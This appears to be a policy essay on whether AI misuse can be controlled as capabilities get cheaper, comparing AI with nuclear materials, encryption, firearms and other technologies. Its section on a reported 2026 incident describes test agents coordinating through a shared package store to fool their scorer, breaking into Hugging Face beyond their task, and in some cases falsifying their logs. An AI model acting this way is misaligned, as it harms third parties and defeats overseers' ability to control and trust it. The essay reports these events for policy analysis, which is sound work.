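Here the function g gives the amount of computation a budget buys, which grows as chips get cheaper. The function f gives the performance achieved with that computation, which grows as researchers find better methods. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

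If a leader spends $100 million on each new model, a follower spends $1 million, and the cost of matching a given model falls sixfold a year for both, the follower matches each of the leader's models 2.6 years later. By then the leader has made another 2.6 years of progress. At the same rate, a developer would lag by four months if its budget bought a little over half as much as the leader's. In practice, followers can also study what leaders publish and learn from their models' outputs, so the lag is not a reliable guide to a developer's budget.

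A lasting lead could help defenders, since the company with the best model could use it to find flaws before attackers find them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues give several reasons this may not be enough. Even an excellent biological model may fail to find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design. Once an attacker's model is good enough for the job, further progress at the frontier may not help the defender much. For example, models that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. The leading company may also need legal permission to work on other people's networks.

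An AI company also has the smallest lead over the most dangerous opponents. It may be years ahead of a lone hobbyist who trains his own model, but only months ahead of a government.

### The uranium comparison

Controls on nuclear weapons have held for decades because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. Better computers have not made it possible to build one with only a few grams.

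Uranium enrichment became easier when gas centrifuges replaced much larger plants, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan secretly sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a country that wants a bomb still needs large numbers of precise machines and tons of natural uranium, which inspectors and spies can look for. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan stress in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that enforcing nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

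Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could watch the big enrichment plants. Later they would have to watch more and more people, and eventually anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She thinks AI is on this path, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop in a couple of years.

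The difference is even larger than her example suggests, because each bomb requires new material, while everyone can copy the same set of model weights once it is published.

### AI's chokepoints

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips, which only a few companies can make, like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips and their buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. A chip could also estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and shut itself down if it were in a prohibited country. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, but that is usually enough to identify the country.

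Toner thinks chip export controls can limit who builds the clusters that frontier models need, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. They can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. American controls also haven't kept Chinese developers from releasing strong open-weight models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. These models might have appeared sooner without the controls, but nobody can measure that directly.

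Large data centers are easy to find because they show up in satellite pictures and use a lot of electricity. Pilz and colleagues note that a small number of cloud companies own much of the world's AI computing power and could check their customers, watch for suspicious activity and shut down harmful models. These companies have occasionally cut off customers, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Such checks could affect people who use large open-weight models, since most of these users rent machines. But a criminal can rent from a less careful company abroad or run a smaller model at home.

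Companies that offer their models as a service have the most detailed control, but only over people who use the service. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* would extend this to biology, so that a virologist could get help after the company verified her identity, but a new anonymous account could not.

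Most people download open-weight models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face, and these sites can remove a model or refuse to list it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Such a ban makes the models harder to get, but it does not remove copies that people already have. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network, where no single site could take them down.

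Before publication, a model's weights are on the developer's own computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that companies can realistically protect them against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable foreign spies. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a license that lets anyone use and change them. Nobody can recall published weights, so nobody has full control over them after publication. A small number of companies, most of them Chinese, decide whether to publish the weights of the strongest open-weight models.

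### What the US government did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. He said he did not intend to require licenses. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic did not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

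The government could do this only because the models ran on the companies' own computers. On June 16, four days after the Commerce Department acted, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February. No American official could withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary framework does not yet cover open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open models but had little reason to invent the debate.

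Early access can still give defenders more time to prepare, because officials learn what a new model can do before the public does and can warn hospitals or utilities. It is hard to judge whether officials have used early access this way. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Four views of what to do with the time

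Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands indefinitely. They reason that threats of retaliation may restrain governments, but terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. They want controls on chips and an agreement among countries never to release the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist. Although they want lasting controls, they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to build resilience. Toner reads their proposal as a plan to restrict access forever.

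Toner makes the best objection, which is that controls on a fixed capability must become more intrusive as it gets cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a defense based on a single chokepoint is brittle. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail at once, and a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that governments would end up deciding what companies and researchers may publish.

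This objection is stronger over twenty years than over five. Even if costs fall sixfold a year, a $100 million capability would take five years to fall to $10,000. Until then, ordinary people will get it mainly through companies publishing the weights. If the few companies able to publish them agreed not to, they could extend the delay from months to years, at least for a capability like expert virology that few honest users need. But the Chinese government and Chinese companies would have to join, and a single refusal would defeat the agreement.

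Toner would accept a modest delay and concentrate on using that time to prepare defenses. Her examples include helping power and water companies rework their security, building new AI models into defensive software before attackers have similar models, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch.

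The main objection to her plan, which she raises herself, is that the buffer may be too short. Several dangers might arrive together. Operators of critical systems may find it extremely hard to change their habits. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. The slow repair of open-source software in 2026 suggests the worry about time is justified. But more time would help only if somebody used it, so the slow repair doesn't show that a different policy would have done better.

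Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first. Better screening of DNA orders, security testing for schools and hospitals, and rewards for people who report flaws all help against attackers, whether or not they use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some delays and think early government testing of new models could give defenders more time if officials do it well. They disagree with Toner mostly about open-weight models. She values the delay before such models are released, while Kapoor and Narayanan see restrictions on them as a step toward a permanent expansion of government power.

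Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at building resilience, and they could point to little federal action so far. Resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. The Next Web quotes another objection from Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, who says that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Without funding, a resilience policy would leave hospitals exposed to whatever the next open-weight model can do.

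The blogger Scott Alexander would wait to see whether open models cause serious harm before trying to restrict them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after one. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter in favor of open weights, and he thinks that people who fight open weights now will lose and waste their influence. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first sign of trouble would then be some costly hacks, or a poisoning that kills two people instead of one, and the government would ban dangerous open models before anything worse happened. If defenders coped, society would have kept the freedom that open models give their users.

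The strongest counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. If serious attempts happen once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt in those two years is about 67%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If AI doubled their frequency, the chance of no warning would still be about 45%.

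He also expects hacking alone to alarm the government enough to act. That is quite possible, but a government frightened by hackers might restrict AI's hacking capabilities and leave its biology capabilities alone. A ban would also apply only to unpublished models. His plan works if the first disaster involves a model that is only a little dangerous, because anyone who wants a copy will be able to keep it.

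## Which features made wide access manageable?

Each of these four plans relies on a different feature of a technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a chokepoint, Toner on time to prepare, Kapoor and Narayanan on defense and recovery, and Alexander on harm that starts small. The histories of firearms, dynamite, printing, encryption, genetics kits and photo editing are a rough check on how much each feature matters.

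### Existing lists

Vermeer compares four technologies on features that affect how well governments can control them.

| Technology | Serious risks | Dual use | Hard to develop | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

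Two of these entries look odd today. Vermeer lists genetic engineering as having no dual use because he describes the policies of about 1975 and treats biological weapons separately. The internet has a "no" for risks because that entry is based on what its designers foresaw, and worries about attacks on critical infrastructure came much later.

Encryption is the only one of the four without physical assets to control. Vermeer draws on its history to warn against AI rules that depend heavily on controlling software or model weights. He also thinks controls work better when the people who develop a technology agree on its risks. In the 1970s leading biologists voluntarily paused some genetic experiments, and laboratories everywhere reportedly observed the pause. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety rules. But in 2018 a Chinese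 scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, which violated his country's regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Professional agreement restrains people who want to stay in the profession, so it would do little to stop someone planning a crime.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask whether a restriction prevents enough misuse to justify the good uses it blocks. In simplified form, they multiply two ratios:

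Misuse-use tradeoff = (total harm from misuse ÷ total value of good use) × (share of that harm prevented ÷ share of that value lost)

A result above 1 means that the restriction does more good than damage. The imaginary 3D printer detector described earlier catches 99% of gun parts and blocks 1% of everything else, when one job in 100,000 is a gun part. Its result is above 1 if the average gun part does over 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary print is worth, or about $5,000 if a print is worth $5. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so a gun part with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death does more than $10,000 of expected harm and meets that threshold. But evasion can matter as much as accuracy. If nine in ten blocked makers get the part elsewhere, the threshold rises to about $50,000, which the same part would not meet.

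*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of response open to a society once people have a capability: avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful act harder or riskier to attempt, as laws against possessing explosives do. Defense keeps the attempt from succeeding, as when encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading a message. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as when a hospital restores its files from a backup.

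Like Toner, they think falling training costs make such measures more necessary. They cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3. Their historical example is road safety in Britain, where collisions with pedestrians rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. They do not claim to know which measures would work best against AI misuse.

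### Six technologies compared

The table compares the six older technologies on seven features. The first row lists the worst known act committed with each technology while ordinary people could freely get it. Many of the entries in the other rows are rough judgments.

| | Firearms | Dynamite | Printing | Encryption | Genetics kits | Photo editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm from one act | Dozens killed | Dozens killed | Many deaths, but only through readers | Indirect, by hiding or aiding other crimes | None known | A ruined reputation |
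| Skill an attacker needs | Little | Some | Persuasive writing | Little | A great deal | Hours of skilled work |
| Physical chokepoint | Factories, dealers, ammunition | Factories, ingredients | Presses, within one country | None | Pathogens, synthetic DNA | Hardly any |
| Defenders' gain from the same tool | Small or negative | None | Large but slow | Very large | Little | Little |
| Speed of repair | None for deaths | None for deaths | Decades | Years to replace a cipher | Months or years for a vaccine | Days to expose a fake |
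| Tracing the offender | Often possible, harder with ghost guns | Difficult | Easier for printers than writers | Harder, though metadata helps | Slow | Difficult |
| Time to adapt | Centuries | 14 years before the first bombing campaigns | Decades | Decades | Over 10 years so far | 27 years from Photoshop to AI face-swapping |
| Outcome | Manageable in some countries | Governments ended open sale | Good over centuries | Manageable, with costs | Good so far | Manageable before AI |

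Chokepoints alone don't explain whether wide access proved manageable. Encryption had none and was manageable, while firearms have several and the United States still has far more gun killings than Switzerland. These cases don't contradict Vermeer's list, because it concerns whether governments can control a technology, and the need for control depends on how much harm people do with it.

Limited harm from each act isn't enough to make wide access manageable either. A gunman rarely kills more than a few people, but the United States had about 18,000 gun homicides in 2023. These cases also can't show whether a technology that lets one person kill thousands could ever be manageable, because none of the six gave ordinary people that ability. Nuclear weapons would have, but governments never allowed wide access to them. This is a serious gap for anyone using history to judge the risk of biological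 attacks.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* offers as reassurance that institutions eventually absorbed every past shock. Its examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the Columbian Exchange, which brought diseases that killed a large share of the people of the Americas. Some institutions did survive both, but institutional survival is a much lower standard than keeping harm bearable.

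The best explanation for encryption's good outcome is that defenders used it too. This can't explain photo editing or genetics kits, where defenders gained little, yet not much went wrong. The need for skill explains those two cases but not encryption, which anyone can use.

Tracing offenders seems to matter less. Encryption proved manageable even though it made criminals harder to trace. Police identify nearly all mass shooters, but many of the shooters expected to die anyway. Fast repair helps with stolen money or a false news story, but it can't undo a shooting. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, American law generally limits a cardholder's loss from credit card fraud to $50, which also gives banks a reason to prevent fraud.

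Time helps only if people use it. The United States took 84 years after the Haymarket bombing to start permanent federal licensing of explosives dealers. Vermeer describes a more general obstacle, the Collingridge dilemma. People can't foresee the harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology has become hard to change.

### What six cases can prove

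Wide access was manageable where defenders gained a lot from the tool or where an attack still took scarce skill, a pattern that fits all six cases. Printing and encryption gave defenders a large advantage, while photo forgery and biological attacks took skill. Dynamite on open sale and firearms in the United States had neither protection. Swiss and Canadian gun permits may partly substitute for a skill barrier, because they also reduce the number of people who can attack on impulse.

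This is weak evidence, because a rule can easily fit six cases by luck. Suppose we count American firearms and openly sold dynamite as failures and the other four cases as successes, then replace the seven features with coin flips. Each feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating the successes from the failures, so at least one would do so about 20% of the time. If we also allow rules that join two features with "and" or "or", as the rule about defenders and skill does, nearly two such rules would fit perfectly by chance on average.

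Changes within a single technology are better evidence. After AI removed most of the skill needed to forge photos, sexual forgeries went from a niche hobby to millions of pictures. Gun homicides appear to have fallen after Connecticut began requiring handgun permits and risen after Missouri stopped. These cases suggest that removing a barrier to attack increases harm, even when most users are harmless. They provide much less evidence about how well defenders will do with the same tool.

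### Building the barrier into the equipment

Governments and companies have tried to build barriers into equipment that can make banknotes, DNA and gun parts. About a third of American states already regulated homemade guns, but New York's law is new in targeting the machines that make them, according to the Associated Press. The table shows the conditions that seem to help such barriers succeed.

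| Condition | Banknotes | Synthetic DNA | Gun parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can recognize the target | Yes, by a hidden mark | Mostly, for known pathogens | Poorly |
| A few companies control most of the supply | Yes | Partly | No |
| Honest users lose little | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Someone helps companies with the cost | Central banks | Rarely | No |
| One failure does little damage | Yes | No | Not always |

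Central banks did most of the work to keep people from copying banknotes in Photoshop. They commissioned the software's block on banknote images, according to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*. Currency News reports that the block relies on a digital watermark hidden in the note's artwork, and that the system's current contract runs until the end of 2029. DNA suppliers, by contrast, mostly pay for their own screening.

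Even the banknote block stops some lawful work, because some countries allow people to reproduce currency for specific purposes, as Adobe notes. But few people need to do this. Restrictions on 3D printers are a bigger problem for honest users. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) points out that New York's rule affects artists, researchers, engineers and hobbyists.

Secrecy also helps. Anderljung and Hazell observe that people can avoid a detection system more easily if they know how it works, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera they know about. Route Fifty reported that central banks supplied their code under confidentiality agreements. California's law instead depends on a published technical standard, from which gun designers might learn what the software looks for.

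Photo-editing software's block on banknote images doesn't have to stop every forgery, because central banks also rely on well-protected notes and public education, as CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. DNA screening needs similar support from vaccines, masks and clean air, because one missed order could supply a pathogen.

### A tool that supplies skill in every field

If the need for skill kept photo editing and genetics kits manageable, a tool that supplies skill could remove that protection. Books and teachers supply skill too, but a book can't answer questions, and a teacher may refuse to help or may call the police. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers reversed a setting in an AI program for designing drugs so that it favored toxic molecules. Running on an old laptop, the program produced designs for more than 40,000 in a few hours, some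 predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. These were only predictions, and an attacker would still have to make the chemical, so Anderljung and Hazell think controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more than controls on the program.

AI can also supply skill in many fields at once. Corsi and colleagues distinguish the breadth of a system's abilities from their depth. A program that predicts protein shapes has depth in one field, while a large language model can have both. Printing served every field too, but readers had to do the work themselves. A single AI release may help with fraud, hacking and biology in the same week. Several adaptation buffers can then run out together, so that police, hospitals and software companies have to adapt at the same time.

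Crude restrictions also block more good uses when a technology is broad. Withdrawing a general-purpose model sacrifices all its good uses to prevent a few bad ones, so it scores poorly on Anderljung and Hazell's formula unless the harm is enormous. Withholding one dangerous ability, such as detailed help with viruses, sacrifices far less, though Bernardi and colleagues point out that it could still hinder students and scientists who fight disease.

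### The attack on Hugging Face

None of the six older technologies chooses its own targets. A computer worm can spread much farther than its author intended, but it follows instructions that somebody wrote. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents at OpenAI attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The company intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, though the test's designers had not realized this.

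*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that on July 8 an agent began leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the assigned hack. But they believed the automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it.

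That search led about 700 of the agents to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials left exposed online, then found flaws that let them run their own commands on the company's servers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." The attack gained them nothing because the scorer did not check their method.

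OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody intended the attack, so it was not misuse, but a criminal could order a similar one. OpenAI expects open models to have comparable abilities soon.

The attack also exposes a weakness in permits and background checks, which work by keeping tools from people likely to misuse them. If an agent goes beyond its instructions, an honest user with a clean record can cause harm too. A prosecutor who has to prove intent may then have nobody to charge.

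OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same test. METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI to analyze most of the records. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI set the scope of their work. These limits make it hard to say how often agents would break into other systems in ordinary use. The break-in almost certainly happened, since Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

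### A tool that can watch its user

AI misuse is also easier to control because a company that runs an AI service can read each request, refuse it and keep a record. A gun dealer, by contrast, rarely sees what a customer does after leaving the shop. Some older products have limited controls of this kind, such as the drones Anderljung and Hazell mention, which stop at the edge of a forbidden area. But a drone checks only its location, while an AI service can compare everything a user has asked for over several weeks.

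That comparison can make a mediocre filter much more accurate. Suppose a filter flags half of all harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and the company investigates anyone with at least three flags in twenty requests. If the errors are independent, the company will investigate almost every user who makes twenty harmful requests but only about one in 1,000 users who make twenty harmless ones. In practice the errors are correlated, because a security professional or a toxicologist will keep asking harmless questions that look suspicious. An attacker can also spread requests across several accounts.

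Records are useful only if somebody checks them. OpenAI had records of the Hugging Face attack as it happened, but learned of the breach only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company had not switched on its monitors for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Records can also be wrong. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified parts of them, though only in small tests.

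The ability to watch users also endangers dissidents, as Gladstein warned, and it disappears when people run a model themselves. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator anyone could download, a user could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.
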